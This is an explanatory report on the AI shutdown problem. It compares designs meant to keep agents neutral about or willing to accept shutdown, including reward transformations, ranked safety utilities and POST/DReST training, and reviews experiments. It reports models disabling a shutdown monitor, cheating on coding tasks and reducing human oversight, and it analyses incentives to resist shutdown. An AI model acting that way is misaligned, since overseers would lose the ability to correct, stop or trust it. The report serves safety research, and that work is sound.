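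The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown brings a reward of 20 and one kind of work brings 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes working forever worth 200 and shutdown worth 1, so the agent keeps working. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training. Every goal that favours shutdown has n such counterparts, one for each state the agent can revisit, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

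Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. He imagines someone coming across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Under the model, the chance of walking away is at most one half and falls with every additional option. But the person's experience with other animals and other people's property makes walking away very likely. He expects the same of current AI systems, so one that would refuse to steal a garden snake would probably refuse to steal an albino one.

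This is a convincing reason not to treat n/(n + 1) as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown. It also affects the calculation for exact ties, because what the agent learned in training can push all the errors in one direction. Suppose again that the errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. If training also made shutdown look 0.2 better than it is, shutdown would always look best, whether there were nine ways to continue or 9,000. It would never look best if training made it look 0.2 worse.

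A small consistent bias can matter more than the number of options. Respect for human requests would bias an agent towards shutdown, while constant practice at finishing tasks might bias it against shutdown. Thorstad accepts that it may be reasonable to worry that current training includes too few shutdown requests. If so, developers have little basis for predicting the bias.

### Errors that push towards shutdown

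Reinforcement-learning agents can also have a reason to seek shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimated chance of dying. The paper proves that such an agent behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero.

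Because death is worth 0, shifting every reward by the same amount can change whether the agent prefers to survive, though such a shift normally has no effect on an agent's choices. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.4 per step for as long as it runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth 4. If designers subtract 0.5 from every reward, continuing is worth −1 and death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, and seeks it if they are all negative.

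The same thing can happen in any system where shutdown simply stops the rewards. Developers sometimes subtract a small penalty at each step to encourage an agent to finish quickly. If the penalty is slightly larger than the average reward, the agent has a reason to end the run early. Having many ways to continue doesn't prevent this if they are all worth about −1 and the errors are small. Developers can prevent the reversal by giving shutdown an explicit reward and adjusting it whenever they adjust the other rewards.

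Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They recognise that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

Their results also describe how AIXI comes to underestimate its risk of death. It never observes its own death, so each risky step it survives makes it more confident that it was in no danger. On the path it actually follows, its estimate of the chance of death eventually falls to zero, however high the true chance is. An agent that was similarly sure nobody would stop it might leave its button alone because it saw nothing to gain from tampering. If an operator's warning then made its estimate realistic, any hidden preference for or against shutdown could start to affect its behaviour.

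### Drift where payoffs are flat

The errors so far were set before the agent chooses, but behaviour can also change gradually when payoffs don't correct it. In evolutionary game theory, successful strategies spread through a population, but a strategy that players never need to use has no effect on their success. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson argued in 1999 that models should include the small forces that move a population in such cases, because they can determine which equilibrium survives.

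Take, for example, a single-round version of the earlier chain-store game with the same payoffs. Fighting an entrant lowers the store's payoff by 0.5, and competitors stay out as long as more than half of the stores would fight. When competitors stay out, the stores never have to act, so being willing to fight doesn't affect their payoffs.

Now add two weak forces (the numbers are invented). New stores replace a fraction λ of the old ones each period, and 70% of the new ones would fight. Competitors also enter by mistake with probability ε, which slightly reduces the profits of stores that fight. If y is the share of stores that would fight, it changes each period by about

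λ(0.7 − y) − 0.5 · ε · y(1 − y)

If λ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, y settles at about 69% and competitors stay out. If ε is 0.1 instead, y falls towards 13%. Once y drops below half, competitors start to enter on purpose, which makes fighting even less profitable. Only the ratio of the two forces determines which outcome occurs. If both were a thousand times weaker, the population would end up in the same place but take a thousand times longer to get there.

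If stop commands are rare during training, or if complying and resisting earn the same reward, the training signal may not correct gradual changes in how an agent responds to them. Weaker influences, including training on unrelated tasks, can then determine whether the agent complies.

The comparison has limits because developers usually train one network, not a population of competitors, and that network uses the same weights for many tasks. Its drift may therefore resemble a steady push from whatever else it is learning more than random replacement. The weights also stop drifting when training ends, whereas an evolving population keeps changing.

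Some of the weak forces in training are easier to identify than those in a population. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the standard form of this penalty, with strength β, the ideal trained model chooses each action with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

If all the rewards tie, training doesn't change the probabilities, so a model that tampered with its button 1% of the time beforehand will tamper just as often afterwards. If β is 0.1 and an error makes tampering look 0.2 better than every other action, the rate rises to about 7%.

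Some developers instead reward an agent for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. With 100 tied actions, this pushes the agent towards choosing each 1% of the time. If one of those actions permanently disables the button, the result is the 63% risk calculated above.

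## Replacing the tie with something more stable

Because so many small influences can break a tie, several researchers have designed agents that don't depend on one. Some of these agents have a definite reason to accept shutdown, while others should stay neutral despite small errors. Each design has drawbacks, and some still contain a tie.

### A bonus for being willing to stop

A reward large enough to make an agent accept shutdown also makes it seek shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) avoids this by rewarding the agent for being willing to accept a change to its goal, whether or not anyone requests one. Hudson calls these changes updates and counts shutdown as one of them.

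The method starts from a goal that the designers have already written and changes it in four steps:

1. Give every action two versions. In one, the agent refuses any update that arrives through the official channel while it acts, and in the other it accepts. Refusing costs nothing.
2. Make the agent care only about the reward for its current action, and set that reward to the long-run value of the action under the original goal. The agent then still makes long-term plans.
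3. Calculate this value as if the agent refused updates, even for the version that accepts them.
4. Add a bonus, δ, to the version that accepts.

If Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and refusing updates, the rewards are

Refuse updates: Q(s, a)

Accept updates: Q(s, a) + δ

The earlier corridor example shows the effect. A reward of 10 lies at the end, an operator tries to stop the agent half the time, and disabling the button first lowers the total reward by 1.

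| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Walk on, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent walks on and refuses. If designers took away its ability to refuse, it would disable the button, because 9 is more than 5. After the transformation, it does best by walking on and accepting. This result requires that the agent be able to refuse without penalty. It then has nothing to gain from disabling the button, so step 3 gives disabling it a lower value than walking on.

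Hudson proves that official updates then have no influence on which actions are best, so the agent acts as it would if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update. Until someone requests an update, it also achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursued that goal directly. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to the agent keeping it, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

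### How large the bonus must be

Hudson requires only that δ be above zero. This is enough if the training system calculates Q once and uses it for both versions of an action, because any error then affects both equally. If a network learns the two rewards separately and each may be wrong by up to η, δ has to be larger than 2η. In theory, designers can make δ as large as they like. Every action has an accepting version that earns the bonus, so a large δ doesn't favour one action over another.

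The bonus therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice between walking on and disabling the button. The agent loses 1 by disabling it, so errors of up to 0.5 in each value are harmless, however large δ is. An error that raises the value of every action equally is also harmless. This is an advantage over the compensation term, where a shared error gives the agent a reason to change the chance of a press.

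But if the agent can disable the button without losing anything, disabling it and leaving it alone are tied. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel loses the agent at least a little. As with the compensation term, this gets harder as agents become more capable. If blocking the channel has some side benefit, the agent will block it.

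### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. In the first, two squares on the way to a target each stopped the agent 90% of the time. One represented the official shutdown channel and the other an unofficial source of interruptions. The agent could disable either square by pressing a button, and could also refuse an official shutdown. Hudson wanted it to disable only the unofficial square.

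Each method had 64 training runs. The table gives the results of tests in which only the official square was active.

| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the official channel |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation with δ = 8 | 92% | 0% |
| Ordinary rewards | 8% | 0% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 8% | 0% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 0% |
| No ability to refuse | 2% | 80% |

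The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as they could, since the square stopped them only 90% of the time. When both squares were active, they accepted official shutdown in 89% of the 64 runs and disabled the official channel in two. When the official channel was off, they reached the target every time, so willingness to stop did not make them worse at the task.

Few of the agents offered an extra reward of 128 for shutting down learned to collect it in 1,024 practice runs, even though reaching the target was worth only 32. All the agents had practised refusing shutdown before these runs, so the comparison may partly reflect the short training.

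In the second gridworld, agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit they picked. Some unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. With δ set to 2, transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test environments, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents with ordinary rewards did so in about 5%.

Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces, compared with 7.82 for agents with ordinary rewards, and they also picked fewer pieces of ripe fruit. Agents given a reward of 64 for each accepted update did nearly as well as the transformed agents when fruit was plentiful, but when it was scarce, only 74% of their tests ended in an update. They often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit.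 The transformed agents had no such reason to seek updates, since they earned δ whether or not one arrived.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt based on the transformation reduced this to 1%, though they still cheated on 92% of tasks. The prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it. The result therefore mainly shows that the models followed a direct instruction. It is weak evidence of how they would behave if developers trained them on transformed rewards.

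### What the transformation costs

The agent has to learn what would happen if it refused updates, even though its developers want it to accept them. Hudson suggests letting the "accept" version refuse some of the time early in training, then gradually less often. Developers therefore have to tolerate some resistance while the agent learns.

The transformed agent, like an agent with a compensation term, plans as though nobody will stop it, so it might begin a ten-year project the day before a scheduled shutdown.

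The basic version also gives the agent no reason to build machines that accept updates. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates. It also subtracts a penalty for creating agents that resist updates, and this penalty is larger than any difference in value between actions. But designers have to know which actions create such agents. Hudson objects to penalising each way of blocking a shutdown signal because designers can't list them all, and the extension has a similar problem.

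### Safety goals that outrank the task

Hudson's bonus protects a single choice. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to protect several by giving an agent five separate utilities:

- U₁, deference: +1 if the agent waits for human approval, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
- U₂, access to the switch: 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as it would be if the agent did nothing, and negative otherwise.
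- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution: 0 if a range of other measures stay as they would be if the agent did nothing, falling to −1 as they change more.
- U₅, the task: anything from −B to B.

The agent maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Each weight is larger than the next, and together they must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B · α₅

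α₃ > α₄/2 + B · α₅

α₄ > 2B · α₅ / c

where c is the size of the smallest penalty, other than zero, that U₄ can impose.

The first condition comes from comparing the worst result of waiting with the best result of acting. An agent that waits gets at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and fails completely at its task. An agent that acts without asking gets at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. Waiting therefore has a margin of at least

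Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

and the first condition makes this positive. Similar comparisons give truthfulness a margin of Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and caution a margin of Δ₃ = c · α₄ − 2Bα₅.

Suppose the weights are 200, 150, 120, 100 and 1, with B = 1 and c = 0.1. The margins are then 58 for waiting, 138 for truthfulness and 8 for caution. If each learned utility is accurate to within 0.001, the weighted sum is wrong by at most 0.571. Every margin is more than twice this error, so an agent that always maximises the learned sum will still wait, tell the truth and avoid unnecessary impact.

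Nayebi's theorem also allows for imperfect planning. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned sum, and let ε_ctrl be the most that better planning could add to the agent's expected utility. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

This bound is conservative. With the weights above and no planning error, it allows a failure probability of up to 34%, although comparing the margins directly rules out failure at the same accuracy. If the utilities were ten times more accurate, the bound would fall to 3.4%.

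Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem's assumption about ε_model is stronger because it requires the error to stay within the limit for every possible history. A learned sum that was wrong by 10 in one case in a million, and exact in all others, would have a mean-squared error of 0.0001. If that one case were a shutdown request, the error of 10 could outweigh the caution margin of 8.

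### Ranked goals over many decisions

The guarantee weakens considerably when the agent makes a series of decisions, because breaking a rule now may lead to larger rewards later. Each margin then has to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where γ is the discount factor. According to Nayebi, designers can achieve this by raising the weights only if γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 when c has its largest possible value of 1. The ranking makes the limit stricter still. The first four weights add up to more than 4α₄, while the caution margin is less than α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. At that discount factor, the agent would hardly care about anything beyond its next few moves. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of the rewards.

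The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of decisions, because one of its factors is the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds. For ten rounds with γ = 0.1, that sum is about 1.1 billion. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance for a long task unless the errors are extraordinarily small. In a later version of the paper, Nayebi acknowledges that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, but hopes they will guide what developers measure and train.

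Even with perfect learning, the agent has to ask for approval before every action. In the earlier example of an assistant with file-deleting code, this rule lowered the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi presents it as an advantage that the agent waits even when an ordinary reward-maximiser wouldn't. Waiting may be worth the lost payoff when mistakes are dangerous, but people would have to review many routine actions.

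### Neutrality without a tie

Thornley wants to keep the agent neutral about when it shuts down, but replace the exact tie with a preference gap. The proposal is called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

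Suppose the agent wants to discover facts. It prefers a long life with six discoveries to a long life with five, but has no preference between either of these and a short life with three. It would still have no preference if the long life had 600 discoveries, so it would pass the small-improvement test for a preference gap, however large the improvement. Errors in the value it assigns to a life can't create a preference between lives of different lengths, because the agent never compares those values.

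Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that this doesn't imply the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside training no action makes shutdown at any particular time certain or impossible. Resisting might reduce the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 10%, but early and late shutdown both remain possible whether or not the agent resists.

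The next step is the principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who likes every flavour in an ice-cream raffle equally won't bribe the seller to favour mint. From this principle and POST, extended to uncertain prospects, Thornley derives a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one.

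In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length, and allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at every length.

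### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine a choice when one option is better for some lengths and worse for others. To make the agent useful in such cases, Thornley adds assumptions about how it weighs gains at different lengths, and derives Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up each option's expected utilities for every possible length and chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

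The agent can therefore still invest. Suppose it could earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, while investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Designers can rescale the utilities for each length to make the agent behave as if late shutdown had any fixed probability they choose. The agent acts as if it were certain that nothing it does can change its chance of being shut down at any moment.

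This improves on the compensation term, which led the agent in the earlier construction example to leave out the machines' shutdown routine. An agent with Neutrality+ would score the software at 100 + 50 = 150 with the routine and 100.01 − 1,000 = −899.99 without it, so it would include the routine. This assumes that its utilities account for what the machines do after the agent shuts down.

Errors that affect every life of the same length equally also cancel. If learning made every long life look 100 paperclips better than it is, allowing shutdown would score 1 + 103 = 104 and resisting would score 0 + 102 = 102. The same error in a balanced design would give the agent a strong reason to resist. Errors still matter if they make resisting look better than allowing shutdown among lives of the same length. Here, the agent makes the right choice as long as each of the four values is accurate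 to within 0.5.

That margin exists only because the agent loses a paperclip by resisting. If it loses nothing, neither option is better for any length, and the agent again chooses at random. Thornley thinks this will be rare, because resisting nearly always takes some time, energy or computing power. Developers could also make resisting worse for the agent by training it to dislike resisting, even if this works only partly, or by promising not to trade with agents that resist.

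### Training an agent to mix

To produce POST, Thornley and co-authors train an agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths. Their reward function, called DReST, gives the agent less for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent goes through the same environment several times in a row, without being able to remember its earlier choices. In round i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

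Here c is the number of coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose. k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length. The discount λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward falls as a rises.

Dividing by m prevents an improvement to one side from favouring that side. If designers put 100 more coins where only a long-lived agent can reach them, c and m both rise by 100 for an agent that collects everything, and c/m is still 1.

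With two lengths and two rounds, a short calculation shows why the agent does best by mixing. Suppose it collects every available coin and chooses the long life with probability p in each round. The first round earns 1 either way. The second earns λ^(1/2) if the agent repeats its choice and λ^(−1/2) if it switches, so the expected total is

1 + λ^(1/2) × [p² + (1 − p)²] + λ^(−1/2) × 2p(1 − p)

Since λ^(−1/2) is the larger factor, the total is highest when the agent is most likely to switch, which is at p = 1/2. If λ is 0.9, an even mix earns about 2.001 and always choosing the same length earns about 1.949. The agent therefore has an incentive to mix, which an indifferent agent lacks. The reward has the same effect as Odd in matching pennies, because the more often the agent chooses one length, the less that length is worth.

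An error in the rewards therefore shifts the mix gradually. Suppose designers underestimate m for the long life, so its reward is slightly too high. The table shows which probability of choosing the long life maximises the expected total (this report's own calculation).

| Excess reward for the long life | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
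| 12% | 1.00 | 0.57 |

If the rewards for the two lengths were only tied, raising the reward for the long life by 1% would make the agent choose it every time. With DReST and λ at 0.9, the increase has to be about 11%. A smaller λ gives more protection because it penalises repetition more heavily.

Thornley reports that the method works on simple reinforcement-learning agents. But DReST rewards random choices between lengths in training, whereas safety depends on an agent refusing to give anything up for a different length in the outside world. The principle about costs connects the two, and Thornley expects competent agents to learn it. For example, an agent that wastes its user's money choosing between two identical cups of coffee is doing its job badly, so ordinary training should correct it.

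### The cost of ignoring how long a life will be

Thorstad objects that longer lives are often better for everyone. In his example, an agent collects coins for two time steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, while an agent trained with DReST presses it only half the time. If a short life yields 1 coin and a long one 100, the DReST agent averages 50.5 coins instead of 100, and this loss grows without limit as the long life yields more coins.

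Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you'll have more money if you don't pay, whether or not you end up in jail, so you shouldn't pay. It fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley considers a similar case, in which someone offers to protect your car for $10, and argues that the reasoning fails there because you prefer an undamaged car. A POST agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but people who use the agent may still want the extra coins. Outside training, Neutrality would also stop the agent from giving up even one coin to delay shutdown, so the agent could lose more than in Thorstad's example.

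Thornley's own example of recklessness shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and earns another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Working carries a 1% chance of early shutdown and stealing a 99% chance. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals, even though this lowers its user's expected earnings from $100 to $3. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is reasonable if the first theft is minor, but it doesn't help with harm that people can't undo.

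The agent can still be careful about some dangers. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. A rubbish-collecting robot that satisfies Neutrality would then wait for traffic to pass. This limits Thorstad's objection to cases where a useful action changes the timing of the shutdown signal.

### Very small chances of survival

Hudson objects that POST agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were certain. Suppose an agent receives such a command and has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. It can tidy up its work, which is worth 1 if it shuts down and nothing otherwise, or prepare its next project, which is worth 3 if it continues and nothing otherwise. Neutrality+ scores these options 1 and 3, so the agent prepares its next project even though it will almost certainly shut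 down.

The closest answer in Thornley's paper is that designers can set the scales so that the agent gives long lives less weight. But they have to fix the scales in advance, and a shutdown command immediately changes the true odds of survival. A scale low enough for the moment after a command would make the agent too short-sighted before the command. Thornley also argues that competent agents never rule out any length of life, which makes the problem hard to avoid because every command leaves some small chance of survival.

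Neutral agents can also arrange to avoid shutdown if they get good news. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only if a coin toss reveals a profitable opportunity. Long lives then tend to be profitable, which raises the option's score from 4.5 to about 5.3. Thornley expects the cost of building such robots to deter most agents. In this case, the cost would have to exceed about $0.42. The agent would also choose the cheapest way to build the robot, which Thornley expects to be one that people would notice.

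### Agents that want to shut down

Two other approaches abandon neutrality. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the final goal of being shut down, but making it complete useful work first. The agent can then prefer shutdown by a wide margin. If shutdown is worth 16 to it and continuing is worth 10, errors below 3 in each value won't make it want to continue.

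An agent that seeks shutdown might do damage to get someone to press the shutdown button, so designers have to make sure that threats and sabotage never bring shutdown sooner than completing the task does. Thornley doubts that such agents would be of much use.

Barrington's absolute duty not to interfere with the button resembles Nayebi's ranking with an infinite weight at the top. No error in the value of the task can outweigh it, so designers don't have to balance anything, but they must still define interference. An agent that misclassifies an action can break the duty without recognising it. Designers must also decide how to treat risk. Almost any action has a tiny chance of affecting the button, so a duty to avoid every such chance would leave the agent unable to act. If the duty applies only above a threshold, such as a 1% chance, a small error in the agent's estimate can determine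 whether it applies.

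## Testing a trained system

Designers still have to test what training produced, whatever they use instead of an exact tie. An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone might be indifferent, have a preference gap, or prefer to leave it alone, and its behavior in a single trial would look the same in all three cases. Testers can distinguish them by changing the payoffs in small steps and recording how often the agent's choice changes.

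### Improving one option in small steps

Testers start by giving the system a choice that affects the trigger. For example, a language model writing a report could hand it in and shut down now, or keep running and hand it in later, with a score of 7 either way. Testers give the model this choice several hundred times in separate sessions, then change the score for one option slightly and ask again.

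The table shows how often different agents would choose to keep running as that option gets better or worse (an illustrative calculation).

| Bonus for continuing | Tie, agent takes the best option | Tie, softmax sampling at T = 0.1 | Margin of 0.5 for shutting down | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 0% | 27% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | Depends on the tie-breaking rule | 50% | 0% | 50% |
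| 0.1 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An indifferent agent that always takes the better option switches from never continuing to always continuing as the bonus for continuing rises past zero. If the agent samples its choices, the change is steep but gradual. An agent that prefers shutting down makes the same switch, but only once the bonus exceeds the strength of that preference. The two curves have the same shape, so testers have to look at where the switch occurs. When indifference is learned, the switch will rarely be at exactly zero. If it occurs at a bonus of −0.03, the agent values continuing 0.03 more than shutting down.

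A preference gap produces a level stretch in the agent's curve, though not necessarily at 50% or for every size of bonus. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, require only that a gap survive some improvements, so a large enough bonus may end it. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between lives of different lengths, so its curve should stay level however large the bonus is.

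Other agents can produce a flat curve too. An agent that samples at a temperature of 10 picks an option that is better by 1 only 52.5% of the time, so small bonuses barely affect its choices. Testers should therefore check, as in the small-improvement test, that the agent reliably chooses the improved option over the original.

An agent with a working compensation term is harder to identify. If the value of continuing rises by 1, the term also raises the value of shutdown by 1, so the agent stays indifferent and its curve stays flat. Testers can detect the tie only by adding the bonus to the term itself.

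### Charging a price for influence

Testers should then let the agent pay to lower or raise the chance of shutdown, since it might prefer either outcome. As calculated earlier, an agent that values continuing more than shutdown by e will pay up to e × Δ to lower that chance by Δ. Testers can therefore find e by dividing the most the agent will pay by Δ. For example, if it will pay at most 0.2 for a reduction of 0.4, it values continuing 0.5 more than shutting down.

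An indifferent agent and an agent with a preference gap both refuse to give up anything for the deal. Testers can tell them apart by making continuing better by 1 and offering the deal again. The indifferent agent will now give up as much as 0.4, unless a compensation term cancels the improvement, while the agent with the gap should still refuse. An agent's willingness to give something up matters more for safety than its choice curve, because an agent that chooses a short life and a long one equally often might still give something up to influence which it gets.

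### Order, wording, copies and task length

Testers should repeat each question with the options in the opposite order and in different words, and plot the results for each version separately. If testers shuffle the options, a model that always answers "A" will choose each option half the time whatever the bonus, just as an agent with a preference gap might. Separate curves would show that it chooses a given option 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other.

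Each separately trained copy also needs its own curve, because pooling copies with opposite preferences can make the combined curve flat at 50% for small bonuses. Testers learn more by using several base models, since copies of the same model probably share some errors.

Small tendencies add up over long tasks, so tests should also include tasks that give the agent repeated chances to affect the trigger. An agent that never interferes in 300 single choices could still have a true interference rate of 1%, which would probably lead it to interfere at least once in 100 steps. This estimate is only a guide because choices within a task may depend on each other. For example, an agent might become more reluctant to stop as it nears the end of its work.

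### The closest experiment so far

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) came closest to this procedure in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents with DReST, the reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length of life. The paper's July version covers gridworld agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers trained the language models on 2,048 prompts, each with a better and a worse option for both an earlier and a later shutdown. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo and can either keep its default shutdown time and score 7 or 6, or request more time and score 10 or 8. The researchers wanted it to choose the 7 and the 10 equally often, and never the 6 or the 8. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about kinds of work that were not in the training prompts.

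They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths:

−Σ p · log₂ p

With two lengths, this measure is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits its choices evenly. Usefulness is the share of the available score the agent earns, given the length it chose. The table compares the language models before and after DReST training. It compares the gridworld agents, which used the common learning algorithms PPO and A2C, to agents trained on ordinary rewards.

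| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Gridworld, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |

A system can get a fairly high neutrality score while strongly favouring one length. Before training, Llama gave the long life an average probability of 79% and still scored 0.709, so the gridworld agents, which scored about 0.75, could also strongly favour one length. The trained language models can't favour one length nearly as strongly, because their average score of 0.998 requires a nearly even split on nearly every prompt.

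This is some evidence of a preference gap, since an agent that only compared scores would take the 10 over the 7. But the models may just have learned how to answer this kind of question. A better check would be to have the same model choose between the short life and a long life scoring 8, and then between the short life and a long life scoring 10.

### Paying to influence shutdown

The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to choices in which the model could give something up to change its odds of early shutdown. In one prompt, they asked it to draft a mayor's speech.

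| | Leave the odds alone | Change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 60% | 30% |
| Score if shutdown comes early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shutdown comes late | 9 | 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds, but a neutral model doesn't, because it would lose a point by doing so whether shutdown comes early or late.

Training roughly halved the average probability of changing the odds. Qwen's dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's started at 0.42 and ended at 0.23. Added randomness alone doesn't explain this, since it would have moved Llama's average towards 0.5. The share of prompts on which changing the odds was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

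The trained models almost never pay to influence shutdown if developers always take their most likely answer, but when developers sample from their answers, Qwen pays about three times in ten. Over ten independent opportunities at their average rates when sampled, Qwen would have a 97% chance of paying at least once and Llama a 92% chance. Training made these models more neutral, but they still do not meet Thornley's Neutrality condition, which requires an agent to refuse every time.

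Three control tests help explain the remaining influence. Qwen favoured changing the odds of shutdown when this raised its score at every length, split almost evenly when it left its score unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. This is roughly what Neutrality predicts, though the even split means that Qwen would often alter its chance of shutdown in such cases. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when this would have raised its score at every length. Part of its improvement may therefore be a general aversion to influencing shutdown, which operators might welcome but which is a preference rather than neutrality.

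The experiment leaves out several of the tests above: improving one option in small steps, raising the price gradually, and giving the models long tasks with repeated chances to influence shutdown. The researchers trained five copies of each model. The average probability of paying varied little between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for Qwen and 0.07 for Llama, but each model's copies all started from the same base model.

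In the April version, Cullen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options. Shuffling stops position from biasing the average, but doesn't show whether position decides individual answers. In that version, they also gave a smaller Llama model the chance to reduce human oversight by influencing its overseer. The model did so on 91% of 100 prompts when trained on ordinary rewards and on 47% when trained with DReST, which is a high rate for the sort of behaviour DReST is meant to prevent.

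### Earlier experiments on simple agents

This work follows an earlier study by Thornley and colleagues, in which the agents had no neural network and learned a separate set of action probabilities for each state of a gridworld. In the main gridworld, agents trained with DReST had an average neutrality of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained on ordinary rewards. The DReST agents' usefulness was slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.94.

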